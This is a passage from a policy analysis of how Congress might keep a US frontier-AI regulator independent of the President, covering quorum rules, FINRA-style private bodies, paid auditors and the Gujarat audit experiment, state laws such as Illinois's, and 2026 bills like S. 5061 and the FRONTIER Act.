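Under the four-vote rule, if the President fired both minority members, he would have to find a fourth member from outside his party and win Senate confirmation. He could choose an independent who agrees with him, and a sympathetic Senate might confirm that person. He could also fire only one minority member as a warning to the other. But the remaining member would then hold the only available fourth vote, and firing that member too would leave the commission unable to issue a licence. The rule therefore gives minority members some job security, as long as the President wants the commission to act.

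The statute would also need to cover decisions other than rules and licences. If the chair alone could grant a waiver, settle a case or close an investigation, the President could help the favoured developer without a vote.

The government would probably challenge a four-vote rule as a limit on the President's control. In *Slaughter*, Roberts relies on Hamilton's warning against giving one man the executive power while making him depend on the "co-operation of others". Supporters can answer that the rule limits what the commission may do and leaves the President free to fire every member. The Federal Election Commission has long needed four votes out of six for its main decisions. The supporters' argument is reasonable, but the Court has not ruled on it since *Slaughter*.

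The practical objection is stronger. A President who opposes AI regulation could fire the same two members on his first day and nominate no replacements. The commission could then not adopt a rule, update its compute threshold or, if enforcement also required four votes, punish a violation. A reader of The Bulwark's *The Supreme Court Broke Independent Agencies* argued, about the Federal Election Commission, that Trump wants a body that cannot act.

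When a board loses its quorum, people waiting for its decisions can suffer. The Merit Systems Protection Board lost its quorum in March 2025, after one member retired and Trump removed another, just as the administration was dismissing thousands of federal employees. The board could not decide their appeals. The employees could not go to court instead, because a federal appeals court had ruled in 2021 that employees must wait for the board even when it lacks a quorum. The judges called the problem a "temporary circumstance", although the gap at that time lasted five years because the Senate was slow to confirm nominees. If an AI commission lost its quorum, developers waiting for a licence would be in a similar position unless the statute gave them another way to get a decision.

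Bednar and Phillips argue that a removal that destroys a quorum may be unconstitutional if it frustrates the President's duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed. Their argument predates *Slaughter* and is harder to win now, because the obvious remedy, reinstating the commissioner, would conflict with the President's new freedom to remove commissioners.

### A default for empty seats

Congress could try to make a stalled commission inconvenient for the President by deciding in advance what happens when it can't act. If companies may train any model unless the commission stops them, empty seats mean no regulation. Congress could instead require a licence for every training run above the threshold, even if the developer has licences for earlier runs. After the two firings in the example, no company could start a new frontier run. Developers who might have welcomed a weak regulator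 would then have good reason to press the President to fill the seats.

This would deter a President from disabling the commission to help the industry, but it would let a President who wanted to punish the industry halt it with two firings. A hostile Senate could also halt the industry by refusing to confirm nominees, and a slow Senate could do so unintentionally. Companies abroad would keep training in the meantime, which would put pressure on Congress to waive the requirement.

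Someone also has to enforce the ban, probably an official who works for the President. In 2024 Congress banned TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. When the ban took effect in January 2025, Trump told the Attorney General not to enforce it, then repeatedly extended that instruction while the app stayed online. He could do the same for unlicensed training runs, though a cautious developer might worry that a later administration would prosecute.

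A more moderate default would probably work better. If the commission lost its quorum, existing safety rules and reporting duties would stay in force, and new applications would wait up to six months for the quorum to be restored. After that, a developer could ask a federal court to declare that its run met the standards the commission had already published. The delay would still give companies a reason to want the seats filled, but nobody could block new runs indefinitely by keeping them empty. Judges would handle these cases poorly if the standards were vague or out of date, and the statute would have to let someone other than the Justice Department argue against the developer.

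The voting threshold should be lower in emergencies. Three votes could be enough to suspend a dangerous training run for 30 days, while granting a licence or weakening a safety rule would still take four. The President's own members could misuse a suspension against a company he disliked, but the company could sue. Licences and weaker rules granted as favours are rarely challenged in court, so those decisions should keep the stricter threshold.

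Congress should be careful about relaxing the quorum requirement when seats are vacant. When the Consumer Product Safety Commission is down to two members, its statute lets those two act for six months. This helps after an unexpected death or resignation. But it also kept the agency running in 2025 after Trump removed its Democrats, so firing them disrupted its work less. Congress could withhold the six months when a removal caused the vacancy, but a President could avoid that limit by pressing members to resign.

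### Clauses that take powers away

A bill could cancel the commission's powers, or move them elsewhere, if the President fired a member over a policy disagreement. The main reason for such a clause is that Congress probably gave agencies such as the FTC their powers expecting them to be independent, as Point of Order's *An Outline of Congress's Interest in the Slaughter Case* (2025) argues. In *Presidential Appointment Power over Independent Agencies*, Campbell (2026) argues that courts that strike down an agency's removal protection should strike down its whole statute, so that Congress can divide the powers again. The Supreme Court has so far struck down only the removal clause, so Congress would have to write a different result into the law.

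Senators had a chance to try a milder version in 2026 with the CLARITY Act, a bill to regulate digital assets such as cryptocurrencies. The bill would have split oversight between the SEC and the much smaller CFTC, giving the CFTC the larger share, according to NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026). Todd Phillips, one of the two scholars behind the quorum research, argued in The Bulwark that senators should refuse to give the agencies these powers unless both parties had members in office. If the President fired everyone from one party, the agencies could not act until the Senate confirmed a replacement. Phillips thinks this is compatible with *Slaughter* because it does not protect anyone's job.

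The bill failed to advance on September 15, 2026, getting 49 of the 60 votes it needed, with all Democrats and four Republicans opposed (CBS News, *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill*, 2026). Opponents mainly complained that the bill was too lenient on the industry, so the vote is weak evidence about how much support Phillips's proposal has. But an AI bill would normally need 60 votes too, which would give senators outside the President's party leverage to insist on such a clause before the commission existed. To add the clause later, they would need enough votes to override a veto.

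The legal risk depends on what triggers the clause. A requirement that both parties have a member in office applies whether a member was fired, resigned or died, so it resembles an ordinary quorum rule. A clause that cancels powers only after a firing looks more like a penalty for using a power that the Constitution gives the President. Its defenders could argue that Congress may repeal the commission's powers whenever it likes, and that courts have long allowed laws whose effects depend on a future event. A court that accepted *Slaughter*'s reasoning might still see the clause as an indirect form of removal protection and strike it down while leaving the commission's powers intact.

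Congress has few suitable places to move the powers. Another executive agency would also answer to the President, and *Bowsher* prevents Congress from giving executive work to an official whom it can remove itself. Congress could approve each large training run by statute, but that would be slow and very political. It could also let stricter state laws apply again if the federal bill had displaced them. This would give developers another reason to oppose a purge, since they would face several sets of rules instead of one.

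Cancelling a power when a member is fired can also help a President who wants less regulation. If the commission lost its licensing power and developers no longer needed licences, a single firing would deregulate the industry. Congress would do better to cancel only the powers a President might use against a company, such as imposing fines or ordering long halts, and to keep companies' duties to test their models and report large training runs.

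## Could independence come from private bodies or the states?

A company's duties to test its models and report its training runs can remain in force even if the President fires the commissioners, but someone still has to check that the company meets them. The President cannot fire a private auditor or a state official, so several proposals would have them do the checking, and some would also have them enforce the duties. Both can measure and publish fairly independently. They have more trouble giving orders, because a private body needs a government agency to back its orders and Congress can override a state's.

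### How FINRA works

AI executives who want a private regulator usually point to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees stockbroking firms. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, a private body that makes and enforces rules for its industry under a government agency's supervision. Members' fees pay for it to monitor the markets for manipulation and insider trading, license securities professionals and resolve disputes, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026). Membership is compulsory in practice, because federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to join a registered association, and FINRA is the only one.

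The SEC reviews most of what FINRA does. FINRA generally has to file a new rule with the SEC, which publishes it for comment and then approves or rejects it. The SEC can also rewrite FINRA's existing rules. In a disciplinary case, FINRA's staff bring charges before a hearing panel, and the firm can appeal to a higher panel inside FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal appeals court. Penalties include fines, suspension and expulsion. An expelled firm usually has to close because it can't serve the public without membership.

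The President has no direct power over the people who run FINRA. The SEC can remove a FINRA director, but only after a hearing and a finding of serious fault, such as wilful abuse of authority, which is close to for-cause protection. FINRA also requires public governors to outnumber industry representatives on its board, to limit the influence of the firms that fund it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.

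But the President can now fire the SEC's commissioners, who can reject FINRA's rules and overturn its penalties. FINRA is therefore most independent in daily work that the SEC seldom examines closely, such as deciding which firms to inspect, and least so when it makes rules.

### An AI version of FINRA

On July 14, 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for AI in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The standards body would operate under federal oversight and have independent technical experts and open-source developers on its board. Industry would provide most of its funding, so that it could hire scarce engineers and pay for the compute that large-scale testing needs.

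The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored high enough on them would count as a frontier model. Developers would share these models for review up to 30 days before release. Sharing would be voluntary at first, but once the tests proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could release it in the United States. The body would update its tests perhaps every quarter and eventually write secret ones so that developers could not tune their models to pass. If the danger grew serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the developers.

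The plan oversees models more than compute. Review begins 30 days before release, so a developer could finish an enormous training run before the body had seen the model. The plan also has no reporting rules for chips or data centres. A slowdown would need legal protection, because competitors who agree to hold back their products risk breaking antitrust law. Brokers have some protection because the SEC supervises their joint rules under a statute, and AI developers would need something comparable from Congress.

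Three days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC. The White House chief of staff was reviewing it, but President Trump had not yet seen it, according to the version in Claims Journal. The plan was meant to satisfy both banks worried about cyberattacks and AI companies frustrated by the government's improvised decisions. It was unclear who would pay for the regulator or what the SEC would do. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX had praised Hassabis's proposal, though their companies would probably join and help fund the new body.

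The SEC seems an odd supervisor for AI models because its authority concerns securities. Congress would have to pass a new law before the SEC could make AI developers join a self-regulatory organisation, and it could name a different supervisor in the same law. Other agencies also oversee such organisations. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission supervises an association for futures dealers, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission supervises the private body that writes reliability rules for the power grid. Fortune (2026) overlooks both when it calls the SEC the only federal agency with explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations and oversee them.

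The administration circulated a draft executive order to create a self-regulatory organisation of frontier developers without Congress, but the effort stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Even if the order had been signed, the organisation would have lacked FINRA's main features, because a President cannot make a private company join an association, pay its fees and accept its penalties unless a statute allows it.

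### The accord of September 29

The administration did produce a looser agreement, a voluntary accord that Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed on September 29. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies made four commitments, including to put controls on their models, to hire an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work, and to have a committee of each company's board evaluate the results. According to the accord's text, it may later make sense to turn these steps into law.

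Trump called the accord "morally binding". The White House announced no way of enforcing it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The FTC may still be able to enforce it, because it can treat a company's broken public promise as a deceptive practice. But the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the White House task force that oversees the accord, and the President can fire him from the FTC at will.

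The task force and the companies first agreed on deadlines for the accord on December 3. Each company is to form an internal safety team and hire its auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027, according to a White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. An auditor could start work a month before there are any standards to audit against. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

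A larger weakness is that each company hires its own auditor. In *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), the head of a firm that sells AI audits says the deal has a "giant loophole" and asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm would benefit from stricter rules about who may do this work, but her question is fair.

None of the four commitments concerns chips or data centres, and two of the largest cloud companies, Microsoft and Amazon, did not sign. The accord adds little to compute oversight and no independence from the President.

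### Verifiers that only measure

In the other main model, accredited private bodies called independent verification organisations would test AI models or audit their developers, but would have no power to punish. Several would compete for the work, whereas FINRA has no competitor.

Supporters used to recommend private auditors mainly for speed and skill, since they can pay more than the civil service and change their methods without years of rulemaking. Wilf-Townsend adds that they would be better insulated from politics. A President's appointees can direct an agency's work every day, but they would deal with a private auditor only when granting or reviewing its licence. If the licence lasted several years and officials could end it only through a formal process, they could not abruptly dismiss an auditor they found inconvenient. Auditors could also give the public an expert view to compare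 with the government's claims about a model.

Wilf-Townsend thinks government has to keep final control for the sake of public accountability, which rules out complete independence. A badly designed private system could also be worse than a good public agency.

Freedman argues in *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn't need one* that AI governance combines a technical job, measuring what a model can do, with a political one, deciding how much danger to accept. Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification. Because *Slaughter* gives the President control of the political decisions, Freedman wants Congress to move the measuring as far from politics as it can. Accredited organisations would test models against standards set by Congress or an agency and report to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, but officials would still impose any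 fine or halt.

Measurement and decision are not always easy to separate. Suppose an auditor gives a model 100 attempts at designing a dangerous virus, and two succeed. That number is a measurement, but the auditor has already judged which tasks to include, how much help to give the model and what counts as success. If the law passes any model with fewer than five successes, choosing five is a political decision. Congress can keep that choice away from the auditors, but it cannot remove all judgement from the tests. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, there is no settled science of testing frontier models, which leaves more room for judgement than in measuring the strength of a cable.

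Freedman's plan would be vulnerable to political pressure if CAISI also accredited the testers, because the Commerce Secretary could have CAISI drop a tester whose results were inconvenient. Freedman says that an organisation which loses its independence would lose its accreditation, but someone has to decide when that has happened. Letting several accreditors, including states, work in parallel would be safer. A tester that lost its federal accreditation in a political dispute could then keep its state clients and go on publishing.

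### Can the government ignore the results?

A reader replying to Freedman's article asked what would make an administration honour a measurement it dislikes. The reader doubted that officials would have waited for a group of private testers to agree before acting on the jailbreak in Anthropic's model in June 2026.

Accredited testers probably would not have stopped the government from restricting the company, since no private body can stop an official who has a legal power and wants to use it. But if they had examined the jailbreak and found the same weakness in rival models, the government would have struggled to explain why it had restricted only one company. Such a finding would be most useful in a lawsuit, where the company could use it as evidence that the decision had no reasonable basis. Export decisions are largely exempt from that kind of review, so in this case the finding would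 mainly have added to public pressure.

The government might instead prefer to overlook a dangerous result. In that case private testers have an advantage over a federal laboratory, because people outside the federal government can act on what they find. A state attorney general can open an investigation, an insurer can raise its premiums, a hospital can choose another model, and someone the model has harmed can show a jury that the developer knew of the risk. Freedman hopes for this when he writes of findings that the states, the federal government and the public can each use. But this works only if the law requires testers to publish their findings. Otherwise a developer's contract with its auditor could keep everything secret, and even the White House might never see the result.

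Congress can also require officials to respond to outside recommendations. When the National Transportation Safety Board sends a safety recommendation to the Transportation Secretary, the Secretary has 90 days to say in writing whether the department will adopt it and, if not, why. Congress could require the same of the Commerce Secretary when an accredited tester rates a model as dangerous. The Secretary could still refuse to act on the rating, but would have to do so openly.

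The need for secrecy limits all of this. A body with early access to every frontier model would become a prime target for spies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article. Testers would have to keep the details of a hacking test confidential, but they could still publish the date of the test, the general type of danger and whether the model exceeded the limit. That would be enough to show that an official had ignored a warning.

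### The auditor's paymaster

An auditor who produces unreliable results is a bigger problem than a government that ignores reliable ones. The best evidence on this comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Wilf-Townsend, who supports private regulation, cites the Gujarat experiment as a warning about it.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran the experiment over two years with the state's environmental regulator. They put about half of 473 plants, chosen at random, under a new system, while the others kept choosing and paying their own auditors. Under the new system, auditors were randomly assigned to plants and received a fixed fee from a common pool. A separate team repeated the measurements at some plants, and in the second year the auditors' pay depended partly on their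 accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate pollution, when the true share was 59%. Many of their false readings fell just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the standard. Plants responded by cutting their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants.

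The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment cannot show how much each one helped. Random assignment might have achieved little without the repeat measurements. The results also depended on a regulator that could punish plants, because a plant has little reason to spend money on cutting pollution if nobody acts on an honest report. Checking an AI audit would also be harder than measuring a chimney again, because two competent teams can test the same AI model and disagree about how dangerous it is.

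Still, most of the design would transfer. Developers could pay into a common fund according to their revenue or compute, and a public body could assign auditors from an accredited list. A second team could rerun a sample of each auditor's tests on an identical copy of the model. Because there are so few frontier developers, random assignment would have to work by rotation, and auditors would have to be banned from selling other services to the same companies. The September accord has none of these features, so its auditors have the same incentives as those in Gujarat's old system, and no regulator backs their work.

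Credit rating agencies had a similar problem. Companies that issued bonds paid the agencies that rated them, and this arrangement damaged public trust during the 2008 financial crisis. The Council on Foreign Relations article recommends that no money from AI companies go to the people who define "safe" and "tested". Industry would instead pay for testing equipment that every evaluator could use. This is stricter than Hassabis's plan, in which one body funded mostly by industry would write the standards and help run the tests. But the standard-setters would then need money from elsewhere, and if it came from Congress or the White House, politicians could control them more easily.

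A common fund also protects auditors from politics better than a government contract does. An administration that pays the auditor can stop paying.

### How much power can a private body hold?

The Constitution limits private regulators in two ways. The Appointments Clause determines who may appoint the people who exercise significant federal power, and the private nondelegation doctrine restricts how much of that power a private body may have.

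Morgan (2026), a lawyer at the pro-business Washington Legal Foundation, argues in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* that FINRA itself is unconstitutional. The Constitution requires the President to nominate federal officers and the Senate to confirm them, though Congress can let the President alone, a court or a department head appoint inferior officers. FINRA's staff examine firms, enforce federal securities law and write rules. Morgan regards this as executive work, but the staff weren't appointed in any of these ways. Morgan writes that "the presidency can't be privatized". The foundation made the same argument in the summer of 2026, in a brief it filed as an outside party in *Kielczewski v. SEC*.

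Courts have accepted FINRA and its predecessor for decades, reasoning that the SEC makes the final decisions. If judges agreed with Morgan, Congress could fix the defect by having the SEC appoint the board, but the members would then be federal officers and would lose much of their independence from the President. The board that oversees company auditors already works this way. Since the Supreme Court struck down its members' job protection in 2010, the SEC has been able to fire them at will. It removed the board's chairman in 2021, a few months after the White House changed parties, and the next chair resigned in 2025 at the request of the SEC's new head.

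*Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024) shows how the nondelegation doctrine limits enforcement. FINRA wanted to use a fast-track proceeding to expel Alpine, a brokerage firm, before the SEC reviewed the decision. The D.C. Circuit temporarily blocked FINRA from expelling Alpine without that review. The majority thought Alpine would probably win its argument that a private body can't put a firm out of business on its own authority, because an appeal to the SEC might come too late to save the firm. The court let the hearing continue and did not rule against FINRA's other powers. One judge would have gone further. The Supreme Court declined to take the case in June 2025.

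A private AI regulator would face the same problem if it ordered a developer to halt a training run. If the halt lasted several weeks, the developer could lose its place in the market before any official had looked at the case. Under the reasoning in *Alpine*, a federal agency would probably have to approve such an order before it took effect.

The Supreme Court was more lenient about advice. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it allowed a private company to calculate the figures behind each carrier's contribution to the phone subsidy fund, because the company only made recommendations and the communications regulator kept the final decision. Under the regulator's rules, the proposed figure counted as approved if the regulator took no action within 14 days. A private body could therefore probably calculate a new compute threshold every year and propose it to an agency that usually agreed.

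However, the supervisor must be able to overrule the private regulator. In 2020 Congress set up a private authority to regulate horse racing under the FTC. A federal appeals court ruled against the law in 2022 because the FTC could not change the authority's rules, and Congress gave the FTC that power within weeks. Giving officials whom the President can fire more control over a private regulator makes it safer from a constitutional challenge. An AI version of FINRA could have some independence in practice if its supervisor usually approved its work, but an administration that cared about a particular rule or company could always step in.

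Verifiers that only measure models are much safer legally, because publishing a test result does not require government power. The problem returns if a law forbids releasing a model until a private tester approves it, because the tester can then veto the release. The required tests in the later stage of Hassabis's plan would raise this problem unless an agency made the final decision.

### State officials

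*Slaughter* interprets Article II, which concerns the federal government, so it does not limit how states organise their own governments. A state legislature could create a five-member AI commission with fixed terms and for-cause removal protection if the state's constitution allowed it. Many states already divide executive power among several elected officials, so their courts have less reason to insist that the governor control every executive official.

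Illinois has used this freedom without creating a commission. In July 2026, Governor JB Pritzker signed the first state law to require annual independent audits of frontier developers' safety practices. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. The law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models exceed a compute threshold, according to Hecht, Barron and Teo (2026), in *AI*. These companies must publish a safety framework, update it every year, report on each model before deploying it, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The law also protects whistleblowers and charges developers fees to cover the cost of running it.

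Only the Illinois attorney general can enforce the law. Voters elect the attorney general, so neither the President nor the governor can fire the person who decides whether to bring a case. No federal AI regulator can now be as separate from the White House. An attorney general still faces political pressures, and one who wants to be governor may choose cases for publicity or avoid offending donors, but those pressures differ from the President's.

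The maximum penalty is only $3 million per violation, which is 0.6% of annual revenue for the smallest company the law covers and far less for the largest. Private individuals cannot sue under the law, so a company has little to fear if the attorney general loses interest. The audits may matter more than the fines, because customers and courts elsewhere can use whatever becomes public. But if developers choose and pay their own auditors, those auditors will have the same conflict of interest as the ones in Gujarat.

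Connecticut is trying a pilot programme closer to Freedman's plan, in which the state approves independent verification organisations to assess AI systems. Freedman says Virginia has also passed a bill on independent verification. A pilot is a sensible way to find out whether enough competent testers exist and whether they agree. The states would learn more if they accepted each other's approvals and had two organisations test the same model.

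Industry can pressure state officials too. A governor who wants a data centre's jobs and tax revenue may not want its owner to face a tough regulator, and a company can threaten to build in a neighbouring state. But a developer can't easily avoid a rule that applies to every model it offers in a large state. In 2023 the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from cruelly confined pigs, although farmers in other states raised nearly all of them. A state could cite that ruling to defend conditions on the sale of AI models.

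### How Washington can overrule a state

States have almost no role in export controls. In 2000 the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that penalised companies for doing business in Burma, because it interfered with the sanctions Congress had designed and the President's freedom to adjust them. A state law against selling AI chips to China would almost certainly fail for the same reason. A state's approval of a model would also not protect the model from an order like the one the Commerce Department sent Anthropic in June.

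Congress can also override state AI laws. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing many of them, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December, an executive order from Trump directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't itself override a state law, so the government has to show that the law conflicts with the Constitution, a federal statute or a valid federal regulation. The FTC's policy statement after *Slaughter* gives it one more argument.

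A House discussion draft released in June 2026 would override for three years state laws that specifically regulate the "development" of an AI model. Hecht and colleagues explain that the term covers what a developer does before deployment, and that laws of general application would remain in force. The draft would therefore block state rules about training, the states' most direct form of compute oversight, but still let states regulate how companies sell and use finished models. It may or may not override Illinois's audits, since a company's safety practices begin long before deployment.

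For now, deadlock in Congress protects state AI laws from a federal override, which would need the same agreement as a federal AI law. Duball reports that after the September meeting, House Speaker Mike Johnson said technological progress had made the House's earlier AI principles obsolete and that consensus was elusive. But a state regulator cannot count on the deadlock lasting, and a developer that expects an override has a reason to comply slowly.

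### Compute tasks within reach

Private bodies and states could do a good deal of the checking in compute oversight but much less of the deciding.

| Task | Private body | State |
|---|---|---|
| Checking reports on data centres and training runs | Yes, if a law or contract gives it access | Yes, for sites in the state |
| Setting a compute threshold | It can propose one to an agency | Yes, for the state's own rules |
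| Licensing large training runs | It can advise, but an agency must decide | Probably, for runs in the state, unless Congress overrides it |
| Halting a training run | Probably only with an agency's prior approval | Probably, on the same conditions as licensing |
| Testing chips before export | Yes, under BIS's rules | No |
| Deciding export licences | No | No |

An auditor can check the size of a training run largely by arithmetic. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations per second, and developers typically achieve perhaps 40% of that during training. A data centre with 50,000 of these chips would need about 58 days to reach 10^26 operations, and with cooling and other equipment it would draw roughly 70 megawatts throughout. If a developer reported a run of only 10^25 operations, the same chips should have run for about six days, and the auditor could use computer logs and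 electricity records to see whether they had run for much longer.

Electricity records can't show whether a data centre was training a model, since answering users' requests also draws a lot of power. The auditor would also need access to the logs. If a developer split a training run among several sites, a private verifier with clients in many states could follow it more easily than one state's inspectors could. But states learn about a data centre well before it opens, because their utility regulators often review large new demands for power and local officials approve the buildings.

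BIS's rule for H200 sales to China already requires an independent American laboratory to test the chips. Similar private firms could inspect chips after delivery to confirm that they were still where the buyer said they were. The firms would work under BIS's rules, so the President's officials would decide what they looked for and what to do about a missing shipment. A law could at least require the firms to send their reports to Congress as well, so that those officials would not be the only ones who knew what the inspections found.

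## How do the bills of 2026 treat independence?

The main AI bills of 2026 would put outside checks on frontier developers but leave the resulting decisions to officials the President can fire. "Independent" in these proposals mostly means independent of AI companies. No proposal in the table would create a commission outside the existing departments. Neither of the two most detailed texts, S. 5061 in the Senate and the FRONTIER Act in the House, would protect anyone from removal.

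Most of the proposals rely on the Commerce Department, and several rely on its National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards and has little experience enforcing rules.

| Proposal | Where the body sits | Who appoints and removes its leaders | What it may order | Who pays | Does it cover compute? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 5061 (July) | AI Risk Board inside NIST | Five officials choose members, with no removal protection | Nothing binding, but developers must give the NSA their models 21 days before release | Public funds | No |
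| AI Risk Management and Security Act (September) | AI Safety Board inside Commerce | The department's head is the Commerce Secretary, whom the President can fire | Binding technical standards and security controls | Developers pay for their own safety plans | Aimed at models |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | A new Under Secretary in Commerce | The Commerce Secretary appoints, with no removal protection | Safety rules and extra assessments; the Secretary can suspend a model | Developers pay for audits and registration | Only through a threshold of 10^26 operations |
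| AI Kill Switch Act (July) | Department of Homeland Security | The President appoints the Secretary and can fire them | Emergency action against dangerous AI systems | Developers pay for their own shutdown controls | Aimed at AI systems |
| Cantwell framework (October) | NIST | The President appoints the director and can fire them | Standards and continuous testing, with penalties undecided | No funding terms yet | Aimed at models |

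### Senator Warner's two boards

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced S. 5061 on July 21, according to PolicySoup's *S. 5061 (119th)* (2026). The bill's text, the U.S. Senate's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026), would have the Commerce Secretary, the Treasury Secretary and the heads of NIST, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency each choose at least one member of the AI Risk Board. The Commerce Secretary would also appoint outside experts, some of whom may work for AI developers. The bill doesn't limit the number of these experts, so the Secretary could choose a majority of the initial board.

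After that, the board would have some control over its own membership. Members would elect a chair, who would nominate a successor for the other members to approve if a seat fell vacant before the end of a term. A Secretary who dismissed a member over an unwelcome finding therefore couldn't pick the replacement, but could appoint more outside experts to outvote the remaining members.

Members would serve terms of up to three years, renewable once. The bill requires the removal of a member who breaks the conflict-of-interest policy or cannot have access to classified information. Members could probably be fired for other reasons too, because courts generally presume that an official serves at will unless the statute clearly limits removal. The access requirement also gives the Commerce Secretary a kind of veto over new members, since the Secretary decides within 60 days of an appointment whether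 to restrict the person's access to classified information.

The board would have little power to abuse. It would design tests for dangerous capabilities and recommend good practice. The main binding duty is for developers to give the NSA access to a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. The NSA could test the model and offer voluntary guidance, but it could not block the release.

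A developer that released a model without giving this access would have seven days to withdraw the model and hand it over. After that, the developer would face a fine of at least $100,000 a day. NIST's director would refer the case to the Attorney General, who "shall enforce" the rule. But courts rarely order prosecutors to bring a case, so a President could still protect a favoured company.

*Slaughter* may have left an exception for bodies that only investigate and inform. If Congress wanted to test it, this board would be a better candidate than most, but Warner's text does not set up such a test, and the board's place inside Commerce would weaken its claim to the exception.

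Warner's second bill, the AI Risk Management and Security Act, goes much further. Its AI Safety Board would set mandatory technical standards and security controls for developers. Frontier developers would have to put safety plans in place and give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. They would also have to report safety and security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security.

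On September 29 Warner asked the Senate to pass this bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, objected. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), Cruz said that the bill would give the board and the Commerce Department too much authority and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also wanted federal standards to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws.

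Cruz's remark is the closest any leading Republican has come to asking for decisions outside the President's control. Ordinary federal judges have life tenure, so the President cannot remove them. Congress could require the Commerce Secretary to get a judge's approval before suspending a model for more than a few days. This would be compatible with *Slaughter* because the Secretary, who answers to the President, would still decide whether to bring the case. Judges on a specialised AI court might understand the evidence better, but their protection from removal is less certain.

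Either arrangement would address Cruz's worry about an overactive regulator. But judges could not replace Warner's board, because someone would still have to write the standards the judges applied.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), led by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists other sponsors from both parties and records the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The July text would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would write the rules, receive incident reports and license independent verification organisations.

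The Commerce Secretary would appoint this Under Secretary without a Senate vote. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that every other Under Secretary of Commerce needs Senate confirmation, and suggests the difference is a drafting accident. In the June version, a director chosen by the Secretary would have run CAISI, Commerce's testing centre, according to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Lori Trahan's office. The sponsors apparently gave most of that director's work to an official with a more senior title.

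Trahan's November revisions would put the work in a Commerce office under a Senate-confirmed assistant secretary. Senators could question the nominee in public about handling pressure from the White House, but the President could still remove the assistant secretary at will.

#### Rules and thresholds

The July text covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including the compute a developer uses for later fine-tuning, which closes one of the loopholes in a threshold based only on the original training run. The heaviest duties apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years.

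The Under Secretary could raise these thresholds but not lower them. A President could therefore have them raised to exempt a company he favoured, but could not have them lowered to cover one he disliked. Only Congress could lower them if smaller training runs became dangerous. The bill requires the Under Secretary to review the thresholds every two years and publish the reasons for each decision, which would make favouritism easier to spot.

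At least every six months, the largest developers would have to hire a licensed verification organisation to assess whether their safety measures were adequate. Since the developer would choose and pay the organisation, the incentives resemble those of the Gujarat auditors who reported false readings. To counter this, the bill would require the organisation to send its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't hold back a bad result. The Under Secretary could also order another assessment to check the findings.

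These organisations would be more independent of the companies than of the government. To get a licence, they would have to prove their independence from the AI industry, and the Government Accountability Office would report to Congress on that independence every year. But the Under Secretary would have to revoke a licence if new technology had made an organisation's methods obsolete. AI changes so quickly that an official could say this of almost any organisation.

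The bill's registration fees wouldn't give the office much independence either. They would cover only the cost of registering developers, so the rest of the Under Secretary's work would depend on the annual budget.

#### The power to suspend a model

The Commerce Secretary, not the Under Secretary, would make the final decision in an emergency. The Secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary but could ignore the advice.

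A suspension would normally go through these steps:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order, which takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. If the danger is too urgent, the Secretary can skip the usual warning.
2. The developer has ten days to request a hearing before the Secretary or an officer the Secretary chooses. The Secretary must rule within 30 days of the request.
3. The provisional order lapses after at most 45 days, unless the Secretary replaces it with a final order based on written findings.
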